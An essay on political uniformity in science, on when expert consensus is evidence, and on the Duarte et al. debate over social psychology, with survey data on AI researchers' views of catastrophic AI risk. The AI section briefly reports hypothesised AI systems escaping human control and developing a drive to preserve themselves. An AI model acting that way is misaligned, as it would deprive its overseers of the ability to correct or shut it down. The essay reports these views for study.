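# Political uniformity in science and the political leanings behind views on AI risk

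## When agreement among experts counts as evidence, and how politics can weaken it

Political homogeneity, in which nearly all members of a group share one political outlook, matters most when the members are experts and outsiders rely on their agreement. Experts who share an outlook may also share its blind spots. The best-known complaint concerns social psychology. In 2015, six social scientists argued that the field had almost no members who weren't liberals and that this harmed its research. A similar dispute exists over artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers believe advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, others think this is far-fetched, and critics of each group trace its views to politics. If the critics are right about either group, its agreement should persuade outsiders less than the number of people who agree would suggest.

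### Why agreement is normally a reason to believe something

Nobody can check more than a small part of what they believe. A patient takes an antibiotic because doctors agree that it works, and this is usually sound reasoning. The doctors' agreement is evidence because it would probably not exist if the drug did nothing, since many of them would have noticed by now.

Agreement among experts is very weak evidence if they are likely to make the same mistakes, however many of them agree. Suppose ten newspapers all report a crowd of 50,000 at a political rally. If each paper sent a reporter who made a separate count, a reader can be fairly confident of the figure, since ten people are unlikely to make the same mistake. If all ten reprinted one news agency report, they would repeat any mistake in it, and someone who read all ten would know about as much as someone who read one. Reporters can also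 make the same mistake without copying. If each paper sent its own reporter but all ten papers supported the party holding the rally, the reporters would all like the crowd to be big. Because counting a crowd involves judgement, all ten might settle on 50,000 when only 30,000 people were there.

Independence is the degree to which people reach their opinions by separate routes, so that one person's error does not predict another's. Copying lowers it, and so does wanting the same conclusion to be true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a test for it, which Boaz Miller discusses in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). On Goldman's view, one person's agreement with another adds weight only to the extent that the person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. A disciple who believes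 whatever a guru teaches would agree either way, so the ratio is one, and a thousand such disciples add no weight to the guru's word.

Experts still have good reason to work together. Miller objects to Goldman that people who criticise one another's reasoning often reach better-founded views than they would alone, and that large groups gain further by dividing up the work, even though both make their opinions less independent. The weight to give partly independent opinions can be calculated, but it always matters whether the experts would have agreed even if the claim were false.

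### Miller's three conditions

Miller argues that an outsider who cannot judge a claim directly may infer that it is true from researchers' agreement when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. This means ruling out other explanations. The researchers may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time off a broken watch. They may share a bias that they have almost no chance of noticing on their own. Or they may have deliberately presented a united front. In 1956, leading American geneticists drafted a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses, because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. An agreement like that would have formed whether or not its content was true.

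Miller argues that these explanations become unlikely when an agreement meets three conditions. One, which he calls social calibration, is that the parties share standards of evidence, a formalism and a basic picture of what they are studying, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. His example of an agreement that fails this condition is the document produced by the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to one scholar, the delegates agreed partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to several readings.

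Another condition is apparent consilience of evidence, which means that different lines of evidence all seem to support the claim and the group has not ignored or suppressed any that point elsewhere. For example, a biologist who sees the same pattern through two types of microscope can be fairly sure that the instrument did not create it. Miller asks only for *apparent* consilience because researchers have several methods for weighing mixed evidence. These methods can give different answers, and they all require judgement, which depends partly on the researcher's background.

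That admission leads to Miller's remaining condition, social diversity. Suppose scientists agreed that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, and both studies of patients and chemical studies of smoke in open air supported them. The evidence would look consilient. If an outsider then discovered that tobacco companies had funded all of it, the companies' money would explain the agreement better than the harmlessness of smoke would, even though the data had not changed. Miller therefore wants the agreement to include researchers with different financial ties, from the public and private sectors, and both smokers and non-smokers. Diversity also guards against influences that nobody has thought of, much as randomising a drug trial evens out differences between patients that the doctors never measured.

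All three conditions come in degrees. A belief that fails them may still be true, and the researchers may have excellent reasons for it, but an outsider can't count their agreement as a further reason to believe it.

### How politics enters

Miller's 2013 examples of diversity concern money, smoking, gender and ethnicity, but not party politics. His argument isn't limited to these examples, and he includes liberals and conservatives when he restates the condition in a later handbook chapter, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker had made nearly the same point in *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003). He held that agreement indicates knowledge only if no subgroup shares an extraneous property, such as an ideology or a joint interest, that could explain the agreement instead.

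Political diversity means that a research community includes people with differing political outlooks. A political skew is a difference between the political make-up of a group and that of a stated comparison group, such as voters in the same country. A skew can be harmless, as it would be among chemists measuring boiling points. Miller wanted both smokers and non-smokers in the passive-smoking case because smoking could plausibly bias a person's judgement on that subject. Whether political views could do the same has to be judged separately for each subject.

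The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks experts can reach a sound agreement without being a diverse group. By Miller's account of the dispute, Stegenga holds that researchers must include all the available evidence, assess it on several criteria, and use methods that limit how freely each person can interpret it. He grants that diverse groups tend to do better on the evidence and the criteria, but thinks more rigorous methods can limit interpretation, and that too much diversity gets in the way of those methods. If he is right, political uniformity is little threat to a field with strict methods, such as the measurement of boiling points. His view gives much less reassurance about forecasts of things that have never happened, such as the danger of AI, because no strict method exists for them and they depend mostly on judgement.

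A politically mixed group can also agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. Miller finds that several unrelated causes happened to prolong the error. A prominent scientist had published a supposed refutation of the bacterial theory, accepted physiology implied that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

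### The disagreement over AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced AI causes human extinction, mass death, or a lasting loss of human control. Concern is the view that such a catastrophe is likely enough to demand action now, and dismissal is the view that it is too unlikely or speculative to demand it. Someone can be concerned without expecting a catastrophe, since a one-in-twenty chance might be enough to act on. The usual worry, as described in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), is that people will lose control unintentionally as companies and governments hand more decisions to AI systems, which pursue the goals people gave them by means nobody wanted.

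AI researchers are nowhere near a consensus on AI risk. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In the 2023 survey, their estimates of the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI ranged from 0% to 100%, according to the paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The latest survey was taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its median estimate was 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Just over half of the researchers gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%. They also split almost evenly on the pace of AI development over the following five years, with 34% most optimistic if it went faster, 34% if it went slower, and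 29% if it kept its present pace.

Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The answers are also old for this field. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have moved, but the earlier survey asked a different question, about which pace of development would make respondents most optimistic.

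Estimates of the size of the danger also depend on wording, so Miller's social calibration matters here too. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a narrower event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. So two experts can agree about how dangerous a given machine would be but give very different numbers because they disagree about how soon anyone will build it.

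*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters of belief. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other cluster see AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

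The clusters are tendencies and overlap a good deal. Of Field's respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The sharpest contrast was between the AI safety researchers, who mostly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, and the academics and engineers, who on average leaned slightly towards it. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and most had been through the same Cambridge fellowship, so their agreement is a little like that of the ten newspapers. A similar problem affects the interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former employees of the big AI laboratories, several of whom spoke openly of human extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,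 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade itself cautions that it found the interviewees through its contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

### Three camps, and the words for their politics

Three groups are the most vocal in public debate about AI risk. The AI safety community is made up of researchers and advocates who mainly want to prevent AI catastrophe. Many of its people and much of its money come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. The AI ethics community is made up of researchers and advocates who mainly want to reduce harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Some of them see talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms. Accelerationists believe AI development should go faster and that attempts to slow it do harm. Many AI researchers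 belong to none of these groups.

In the American studies that supply most of the evidence, "liberal" means left of centre, whereas in much of Europe it suggests support for free markets. A progressive is someone on the political left who emphasises equality and correcting social injustice. Researchers commonly measure politics by asking people to place themselves on a single scale from left to right, or from very liberal to very conservative. That scale has no place for libertarians, who favour individual liberty and free markets and distrust state power. A libertarian who wants low taxes and legal drugs may reasonably choose the middle, next to someone with moderate views on everything, so a researcher who relied on the scale alone could describe a group as balanced when half of it was libertarian. This is a serious gap in the case of AI, since much of the disagreement is over whether governments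 should restrain private companies.

How much the politics of these camps matters depends on the answers to three questions. Does political uniformity distort research, or do the ordinary methods of science correct for it? Do people's views on AI catastrophe follow their politics? If they do, how much less should an outsider trust a camp's agreement, applying the same test to those who fear a catastrophe and those who dismiss the risk?

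## The case that political uniformity damages research

Social psychology, the study of how people judge, influence and treat one another, was already in trouble when *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* appeared in 2015. Well-known findings had failed to replicate, a handful of researchers had committed fraud, and the main professional society had convened a task force on research practices. Duarte, Crawford and four colleagues, a group of five social psychologists and a sociologist, thought that people looking for causes of these problems had largely overlooked the field's political homogeneity.

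None of the six was a conservative. They described themselves as one liberal, one centrist, two libertarians, one person whose politics fit neither left nor right, and one "contrarian" who thought scholars should judge work on its merits and not ask about politics. This makes it hard to dismiss their argument as conservative special pleading, although at least three of them belonged to groups they wanted the field to recruit.

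### How lopsided the field is

Surveys gathered by Duarte and colleagues found that 84% of American academic psychologists were liberal and 8% were conservative, a ratio of more than ten to one. Among Americans generally, conservatives outnumbered liberals by about two to one. In the social sciences, 58–66% of professors were liberal and 5–8% were conservative, and the proportions in the humanities were similar. But surveys found roughly as many conservatives as liberals in business, engineering, the health sciences and computer science. Many AI researchers trained in computer science, so they may not share psychology's political skew.

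In the 1920s, psychology professors were as likely to report voting Republican as Democrat, and as late as 1960 a substantial minority voted for Nixon. By 2006, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than eleven to one. In *It's finally out*, a summary of the paper he co-wrote, Haidt (2015) dates most of the change to the years after 1990, when baby boomers took over from a retiring generation. The older figures are a weak guide to ideology because they record voting and party membership from a time when there were many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats. Some of the later rise in the ratio may just reflect liberals leaving the Republican Party.

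The authors had only two sources on social psychology itself, and they admitted that both were imperfect. One was a show of hands that Haidt took from an audience of about 1,000 at the field's main annual meeting in 2011. He counted 3 conservatives, 12 libertarians and 20 moderates, and estimated that about 80% of the room were liberals, or 267 for every conservative. The authors say this ratio is surely too high, since conservatives may not have wanted to raise a hand in front of their colleagues. They add that if conservatives were especially reluctant, that illustrates the problem.

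For *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology* (2012), Inbar and Lammers invited all 1,939 people on the professional society's mailing list to take two anonymous online surveys. Of the 292 people who answered the second, 85% called themselves liberal overall, 9% moderate and 6% conservative. Inbar later told Duarte and colleagues that 10% of the faculty members were conservative, but only 2% of the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, so the next generation looked likely to be even more uniform.

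Inbar and Lammers also asked about separate issues, and the answers show a difference that the 6% figure alone does not: social psychologists leaned left on economics too, but less uniformly than on social issues. In their first survey, of 508 people, 4% were conservative on social issues, 18% on economics and 10% on foreign policy. Respondents also overestimated how far left their colleagues were on economics and foreign policy.

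### Where the politics gets in

The sociologist Christian Smith has described a story he thinks left-leaning sociologists share: most people once suffered under unjust and unequal traditional societies, modern liberal democracies freed many of them, and the task now is to finish that work. Duarte and colleagues think social psychologists plausibly share this story too. They worry that when nearly everyone in a field believes it, nobody will notice it influencing the research.

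Political bias can enter a study through its measurements. Feygina and colleagues (2010) studied why some people deny "environmental realities", and whether this was related to a wish to defend the existing social order. They measured denial by asking people how far they agreed with various statements. Agreeing that the Earth "has plenty of natural resources" if we learn to develop them raised a person's denial score, as did disagreeing that "we will soon experience a major environmental catastrophe".

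Duarte and colleagues object that people can only deny facts, and that neither of these statements is a fact, because "soon" and "plenty" are undefined. Someone could think that resources are plentiful and still accept that they are limited. The earlier researchers whom Feygina and colleagues cited for these questions described them as measuring attitudes, or "primitive beliefs", and never mentioned denial. Duarte and colleagues suggest that a researcher could measure real denial by showing people a time-lapse film of the sea rising over an island and asking whether the sea was rising.

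In 1994 Tetlock, one of the six, had proposed a check for this kind of mistake, called the turnabout test. A researcher reverses the politics of a study and asks whether it would still look like good science. One of the items that Feygina and colleagues used was the prediction that humans "will eventually learn enough about how nature works to be able to control it", and people who agreed with it scored higher for denial. In a field full of conservatives, researchers might score the item the other way round and report that anyone who disagrees is in denial about human creativity. Liberal psychologists would rightly object that the item is a guess about the future, and that doubting it is no sign of a psychological problem. The same objection applies to counting agreement as denial.

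A questionnaire about AI would fail the same test if it counted doubt about an AI catastrophe as "denial of AI risk" or belief in one as "susceptibility to hype".

Politics can also affect which questions researchers ask. According to Duarte and colleagues, social psychologists had been declaring stereotypes inaccurate since the 1930s without evidence that they were. Some stereotypes are too crude to test, but others amount to estimates, such as the share of a group that drops out of high school, and a researcher can compare these with the real figures. The person who began to do this rigorously, in 1978, was Clark McCauley, one of the field's very few open conservatives. The authors say that dozens of studies have since found stereotype accuracy to be one of the most robust effects in social psychology. (Being right about a group's average does not, of course, make it fair to judge any one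 member by it.)

They treat this as a clear example of what a dissenter can contribute. It is a good example, but only one, and their evidence comes mostly from a review by Lee Jussim, one of the six co-authors. Nobody can say how long it would have taken a liberal to ask the same question.

The paper's other example of a neglected topic is prejudice, which psychologists long associated with the political right. Most of the studies behind this view measured prejudice against low-status or left-leaning groups, such as African Americans and Communists. When researchers added groups such as religious Christians, they found prejudice on the left as well. One of these researchers was a libertarian, and the paper argues that his politics helped him see the gap. But Crawford, who worked on the same problem, calls himself a liberal, and the paper accepts that people can ask such questions whatever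 their politics. It claims only that a field with more non-liberals would probably ask them sooner.

The paper's remaining concern is that researchers who dislike conservatives may describe them wrongly. Altemeyer (1996) asked people about mandatory prayer in schools. Those who scored high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, who tend to be socially conservative, were more favorable to mandatory Christian prayer in American schools than to mandatory Muslim prayer in Arab ones. Low scorers opposed both. From this and other results, he concluded that high scorers were rigid and hypocritical and that low scorers were consistent and fair-minded.

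Crawford suspected that the wording of Altemeyer's question had produced the result. People who value individual freedom object to all mandatory prayer, so the question gave them no chance to favour one religion. In 2012 Crawford ran the study again with voluntary prayer, which both groups could accept. High scorers still favoured Christian prayer over Muslim prayer, but low scorers now favoured Muslim prayer over Christian. When he also asked how harshly a general should be punished for criticising the president, low scorers were harsher on a general who had criticised Obama than on one who had criticised Bush, while high scorers treated the two alike.

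Duarte and colleagues say that results from seven such scenarios fit the same explanation, that either side can look biased depending on the situation the researcher picks. I find this their most convincing example because Crawford tested his objection to Altemeyer's wording with an experiment that could have proved Altemeyer right.

"Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science" limits its criticism to part of the field. It says that in many and perhaps most areas of social psychology, the lack of political diversity does not threaten the validity of particular studies. It finds the problem mainly in research on subjects the political left cares about, such as race, gender, inequality and the environment, and in research on conservatives themselves. Even there, the paper does not suggest that most studies are wrong, and it names several researchers whose work on charged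 topics it considers balanced. It argues that researchers as a group may fail to reach the truth if none of them is inclined to frame the question differently. Anyone who wants to apply this argument to AI therefore has to show that AI risk is a politically charged question, not merely that the people who study it have political views.

### Why dissent should help

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to play down the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Intelligence offers little protection against it. Perkins and colleagues (1991), whom Duarte and colleagues cite, found that people with higher IQs could think of more reasons for their own side of an argument, but no more for the other side. Courses in critical thinking suppress the bias only temporarily. But people are very good at spotting flaws in evidence for views they do not share,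 so Duarte and colleagues favor political diversity among researchers over trying to rid each one of the bias.

Critics of political uniformity expect politics to affect research most in peer review. Before a journal publishes a paper, other researchers in the field look for faults in it. If these reviewers all share the same politics, they may go easy on papers with welcome conclusions and work hard to find faults in the rest, as two older experiments with reviewers suggest. Over the years, the welcome claims become accepted because nobody has challenged them very hard. By Goldman's test, agreement formed this way is weak evidence, since reviewers might well have let the same claims through if the claims had been false.

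Dissenters may help even when they are wrong. In some research on small groups, people in the majority think more carefully once somebody disagrees with them. If the minority has the better argument, it may win the others over. If it doesn't, the majority has reason to be more confident in its view, which has survived a serious challenge.

Most of this evidence comes from organisations and laboratory groups, and little of it is about politics. "Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science" does cite a 1965 experiment in which pairs made up of a liberal and a conservative found more creative solutions than like-minded pairs to problems such as how a person of average talent could become famous. Those problems are very different from designing a questionnaire or reviewing a paper. The paper concludes that there are "grounds for hypothesizing" that political diversity would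 improve the field, which is a much more cautious claim than its title.

### Why there are so few conservatives

Duarte and colleagues reviewed the research and found that it does not support the popular explanation for political uniformity, that liberals are cleverer. Social conservatism goes with lower scores on tests of cognitive ability, but economic conservatism goes with higher ones. They also doubt that education makes people liberal, because students tend to drift towards the politics of the students around them, whether liberal or conservative.

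They do accept that liberals are more drawn to academia. Liberals score higher on openness to experience, a personality trait associated with academic careers, and they start college more interested in doctorates and less interested in money. Once a field is known as liberal, conservatives who expect not to fit in stay away, which makes it even more liberal. Haidt thinks the field would lean left even without discrimination, though it would keep some diversity.

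A field with few conservatives has the same blind spots whether it drove them out or lost them for innocent reasons. The cause does matter for whether anyone has treated them unfairly, and the authors apply the turnabout test to their colleagues on this question. Social scientists tend to reject the excuse when companies or engineering departments say that they employ few women because women prefer other work, but many of them readily accept it for conservatives.

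In Inbar and Lammers's survey, 14 of 17 conservatives and 18 of 25 moderates said that the climate was at least somewhat hostile towards their political beliefs, compared with only 7% of liberals. The numbers of conservatives and moderates are very small, but the moderates' answers suggest that the discomfort is not limited to conservatives. One former graduate student told Haidt that whenever the death of a soldier in Iraq made the headlines, a professor sent an email blaming the student for not having supported John Kerry against George W. Bush.

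Inbar and Lammers also asked people directly whether they would discriminate. They asked whether respondents would be inclined to vote for the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates, whether a conservative perspective would count against a paper or a grant application, and whether they would hesitate to invite a conservative colleague to a symposium. Answers ran from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), with 4 meaning "somewhat". The table's figures for liberals come from Duarte and colleagues' reanalysis of the same survey.

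| Decision | Liberals answering 2 or more | Liberals answering 4 or more | All respondents answering 4 or more | All respondents who expected 4 or more from colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 82% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 82% | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| Reviewing a paper | 78% | 21% | 19% | 34% |
| Inviting to a symposium | 56% | 15% | 14% | 30% |

The 82% in the first column includes everyone who ticked 2 or higher, so I would put more weight on the second column. That result is still bad, with more than two in five liberals saying they would be at least somewhat inclined to pass over an equally qualified conservative.

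One objection is that reviewers might dislike any paper with a political slant. Inbar and Lammers reply that more liberal respondents were more willing to mark down conservative work, which would be odd if they objected to all slants equally. Those who would mark it down also tended to say that they would discriminate in hiring and invitations, where the objection does not apply. But Inbar and Lammers did not ask about discrimination against liberals, so their survey cannot show whether conservatives would discriminate less if they were in charge. Only about 15% of the people they invited took part in this second survey.

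Duarte and colleagues borrow most of their proposed remedies from an American Psychological Association report on other kinds of diversity. They want professional societies to adopt a policy against political discrimination, find out how members of political minorities experience the field, list non-liberal researchers who could act as reviewers, and help non-liberal doctoral students with awards and travel money.

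### Evidence since 2015

The most direct later support concerns self-censorship among professors. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, again including Tetlock, interviewed 41 scholars about which research conclusions were taboo. They then put ten of these to psychology professors at 133 American universities, including that gender bias is not the most important reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering, and that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. On each of the ten, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others completely certain that it was false.

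For nine of the ten conclusions, the professors who believed the conclusion were more reluctant to share their views in settings such as a conference. The exception was the claim that universities discriminate against Black people, where the doubters were more reluctant. Professors further to the right held back more on all ten, although "right" is relative here, since 93% of the sample placed themselves at the centre or to the left of it. Someone who judged opinion in the field by what professors say in public would therefore underestimate how many accept the taboo conclusions. Clark and colleagues take no position on whether any of these conclusions is true.

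Tenure did not seem to reduce self-censorship, since tenured and untenured professors both scored about 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. They most feared attacks on social media (64) and ostracism by their peers (55), which tenure does not protect against, and worried much less about being fired (18). Yet most thought research should not be suppressed on moral grounds, and on average they felt contempt for colleagues who petition to retract papers for that reason. Some may therefore stay silent because they misjudge what their colleagues think. The survey is limited because only 470 of the 4,603 professors invited answered any questions, and people who hide their views from colleagues may also hide them from researchers.

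Younger academics may be less tolerant. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a review, reports surveys of American, British and Canadian academics in which between 9% and 25% supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who had reported controversial findings. The review gives the figure for doctoral students as 43%.

Manzi (2026), in *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024*, tried to measure the politics of the research itself. The study used a large language model to rate almost 600,000 abstracts from 0 (far right) to 10 (far left) by the standards of American politics in 2025. About 180,000 of the abstracts had some bearing on current political debates, and roughly 90% of these leaned left. The average was left of centre in every discipline in every year. Every discipline also moved left between 1990 and 2024, and the disciplines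 furthest to the left generally had the least variety. Most of the drift came from new researchers joining a field, and much less came from older ones changing their minds.

Manzi tested the model on articles from well-known political organisations, which it placed on the correct side, and on papers in theoretical mathematics, in which it found no politics. But *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study, lists several reasons for caution. Researchers may use fashionable political language in an abstract to catch an editor's eye. A paper that counts as progressive in America might be moderate in Britain. The model is itself biased, and it may rate a paper as left-leaning just because it is about climate change or racial justice. Even a perfect measurement would not show that the research was wrong, since the evidence on some questions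 may favour the left. Manzi himself is a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, according to a passage by Andrew Hartz and Eric Kaufmann that Kling quotes on his blog.

Other researchers have also found a left-wing slant in some fields, using a quite different method. *Is Social Science Research Politically Biased* (ProMarket, 2023) examines which think tanks cite which academic papers, on the assumption that think tanks mostly cite work that suits them. Economics and political science leaned left by this measure, but finance and accounting leaned right, even after the researchers allowed for differences in topic. Duarte and colleagues' argument about psychology should also apply to finance and accounting, with the politics reversed.

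Hess's opinion column *Do Campus Monocultures Create Groupthink* describes how Jon Shields and two colleagues searched 27 million university syllabi for the books assigned on subjects such as abortion and racial bias in criminal justice. The most widely assigned were well-known left-leaning works, and about nine times out of ten the lecturer assigned nothing that offered a competing view. If that is typical, many future researchers will see only one side of these arguments as students.

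Worried about the state of the humanities and social sciences, the heads of Vanderbilt University and Washington University commissioned a report from ten academics. Rosen, Rubin, Wilentz and colleagues (2026) submitted the *State of Scholarship Report* in April. According to one commentator, in *What does it mean for social science scholarship to be "ideological"?*, they found "some signs of the pathologies" in most of the fields they looked at, including careful scholarship giving way to political goals, but thought fields differed a good deal.

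## The case that a political skew does little harm or is the wrong thing to fix

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed 33 commentaries with Duarte and colleagues' paper. In a blog post, *Political diversity in social psychology*, Crawford (2015) called it a "big surprise" that most of them were supportive. In their formal reply, *It may be harder than we thought*, Crawford, Duarte and colleagues (2015) noted that no commentator denied that political homogeneity can in principle distort a field's conclusions. This agreement leaves open how often the distortion happens. Most of the disagreement was about the remedy.

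Four commentaries on the paper were especially critical. The social psychologist Alice Eagly said the paper misdescribed her field. The statistician Andrew Gelman and the sociologist Neil Gross thought it called for major changes on the basis of "sheer speculation". Beate Seibt and three colleagues denied that conservatism was the missing viewpoint, and the anthropologist Richard Shweder feared that the proposed remedy would make things worse.

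### Liberals may simply want the work more

Eagly thinks liberals are drawn to social psychology because they believe it produces knowledge that can help to change society. Hibbing, Smith and Alford suggest that conservatives might stay away because they are more likely to think that the human condition is flawed and hard to remedy, which can make social research look pointless to them. The three political scientists would welcome more conservative colleagues, but doubt that many would come even if the field became friendlier.

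Academics differ from the public in religion as well as politics. The psychologist Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi cites surveys in which about 64% of professors at elite American universities were non-believers, compared with under 5% of the population. Only 7% of the biological and physical scientists in the National Academy of Sciences believed in a personal God, but few people would distrust physics for that reason. Gelman and Gross add that army officers and business executives lean right, and that it isn't clear how anyone would balance them.

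Hilbig and Moshagen doubt that psychologists are far to the left. They used a database of party manifestos from more than 50 countries, which places America's Democrats near the middle of the world's parties and its Republicans well to the right. Both parties have moved right since the 1980s, so psychologists who seem to have drifted left may have stayed where they were.

Crawford and colleagues accept that self-selection explains part of the skew, but they ask whether topics in social psychology naturally appeal to liberals or whether liberals have chosen topics that appeal to them. Beit-Hallahmi had pointed out that Democrats were most dominant at the most prestigious Californian universities. Crawford and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept the same reasoning about the shortage of women or African Americans in science. They reply to Hilbig and Moshagen that surveys of psychologists'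 opinions on particular issues also show a skew. They would change their minds if research found that around 20% of social psychologists belonged to moderate right or libertarian parties and held non-left views.

These replies mostly succeed. A field can be centrist by world standards and still have no one who would object to a loaded question about American conservatives. Self-selection partly rebuts the charge of unfairness, but some psychologists have admitted that they would discriminate. The field would also have the same blind spots even if self-selection caused the skew.

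A stronger version of the argument is that people who study a subject closely move left because the facts point that way. Their agreement would then be no more suspicious than agreement among geologists about the age of the Earth. It would pass Goldman's test, since it would not have formed if the facts had been different. But Beit-Hallahmi himself says that political views and career interests settle in late adolescence, which is when young nonconformists start moving towards academic careers. If so, most psychologists were liberal before they had read much psychology. Anyone defending a camp in the AI debate this way would have to show that its members reached their view of the risk by studying it.

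### Open criticism may remove the bias anyway

A biased scientist can still do good science if colleagues catch the mistakes. Eagly argues that liberal psychologists must follow the same rules of evidence as conservative ones, and that bias tends to disappear over time. Her example is a 2003 review by John Jost and colleagues that linked conservatism to dogmatism and fear. Other researchers soon challenged it with contrary evidence. She also rejects the claim that psychologists can't accept findings that stereotypes are accurate. She and Wendy Wood had reviewed numerous studies in which people's beliefs about sex differences matched the measured differences fairly well, and their colleagues do not seem to have objected.

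Shweder appeals to the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of a self-correcting scientific community. These include disinterestedness and organised scepticism, but not a balance of political beliefs.

Evolutionary psychologists may be the best example of researchers whose politics do not control their results. Tybur and Navarrete cite a survey of 168 doctoral students in which all 31 evolutionary psychologists placed themselves on the liberal side of the scale. Only two of them were Republican or libertarian, compared with roughly one in six of the other students. Yet evolutionary psychologists have proposed explanations of racial prejudice and sexual coercion that many liberals dislike, and critics have accused them of promoting a conservative agenda. Tybur and Navarrete credit evolutionary theory, which generates predictions that don't depend on anyone's politics. Social psychologists have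 no such overarching theory, so they can more easily pick hypotheses they like.

Crawford and colleagues agree that psychologists can police themselves, but say that not all of them will, because people are bad at noticing their own biases. They describe how a false but politically welcome claim could spread. Suppose that an effect does not exist. An honest test would still find it 5% of the time by chance, and a researcher who tries several analyses and reports the best one might find it 30% of the time. Out of 100 such tests, 30 would be positive. If researchers are three times as likely to submit positive results as negative ones, and journals are three times as likely to accept them, each positive result would be nine times as likely to be published as each of the 70 negatives. About four-fifths of the published studies would then support an effect that does not exist.

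The authors admit that such a calculation is not evidence that the bias actually accumulates. But they point out that the field's leading journal had just published a calculation of the same form, showing how tiny racial biases might add up to serious harm. A reader should accept both arguments or neither.

They are right about consistency, but the numbers also support their critics. If the researchers analysed their data honestly, the share of published studies supporting the false claim would fall from four-fifths to about a third. If researchers also submitted negative results as readily as positive ones, and journals accepted them equally, it would fall to 5%. Researchers can register their analyses in advance, and journals can accept negative results, without anyone asking about politics. The case for political diversity is strongest where these reforms would not help, as with a question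 that nobody thinks to ask or a questionnaire that counts disagreement as "denial".

Gelman and Gross wrote that they had seen no good evidence that politically mixed fields have higher standards or fewer failed replications, and knew of no systematic attempt to find out. The experiments that Duarte and colleagues cited were on small groups, which may behave very differently from a whole discipline.

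In response, Crawford and colleagues wonder whether Gelman and Gross would want more research before supporting gender diversity, and point out that social scientists often apply the results of small experiments to large populations. Neither answer works, because the first shows at most that Gelman and Gross might be inconsistent, and the second doesn't add to the thin evidence. The evidence that other kinds of diversity help is also mixed. According to *The Diversity Gap*, a paper on when diversity improves science, quantitative studies sometimes find a benefit but often find no effect, or even harm.

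Ditto et al. (2015), in *Political Bias is Tenacious*, predict that adding non-liberals to the field might broaden its questions and data but would be unlikely to bring it to the truth any faster. They argue that people on both sides show partisan bias, which often gets worse with cognitive sophistication, so clever conservatives would not necessarily correct clever liberals. That seems about right on the evidence of 2015, though comparing how often liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning findings replicate would be a more direct test than anything either side of the debate offered then.

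### Party labels are a poor guide to useful disagreement

Seibt and colleagues object that the dispute uses American categories. One of them was at Haidt's show of hands in 2011 and could not take part because none of his options fitted. They say American liberals and conservatives look much alike to many Europeans, since both are sceptical of the welfare state. They also think some of social psychology's faults suit conservatives better than liberals, such as its habit of treating people as separate individuals and neglecting their relationships and groups.

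Bilewicz and colleagues surveyed 132 social psychologists in four countries. Those in the United States and Britain leaned left on both social and economic issues. Those in Poland and Hungary leaned left on social issues but somewhat right on economic ones. Psychologists in that region also tended to study different failings, such as complaining, a sense of entitlement and the belief that the world is unjust. Polish researchers used the implicit association test, which Americans had developed to study racial bias and stereotyping, to measure consumers' feelings about brands.

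Bilewicz and colleagues suspect that the underlying bias is about class. Psychologists are usually middle-class, and in both Western countries and post-Communist Eastern Europe they treat attitudes common among poorer people as something to explain. If that is right, hiring more conservatives would not help much, because they would be middle-class too.

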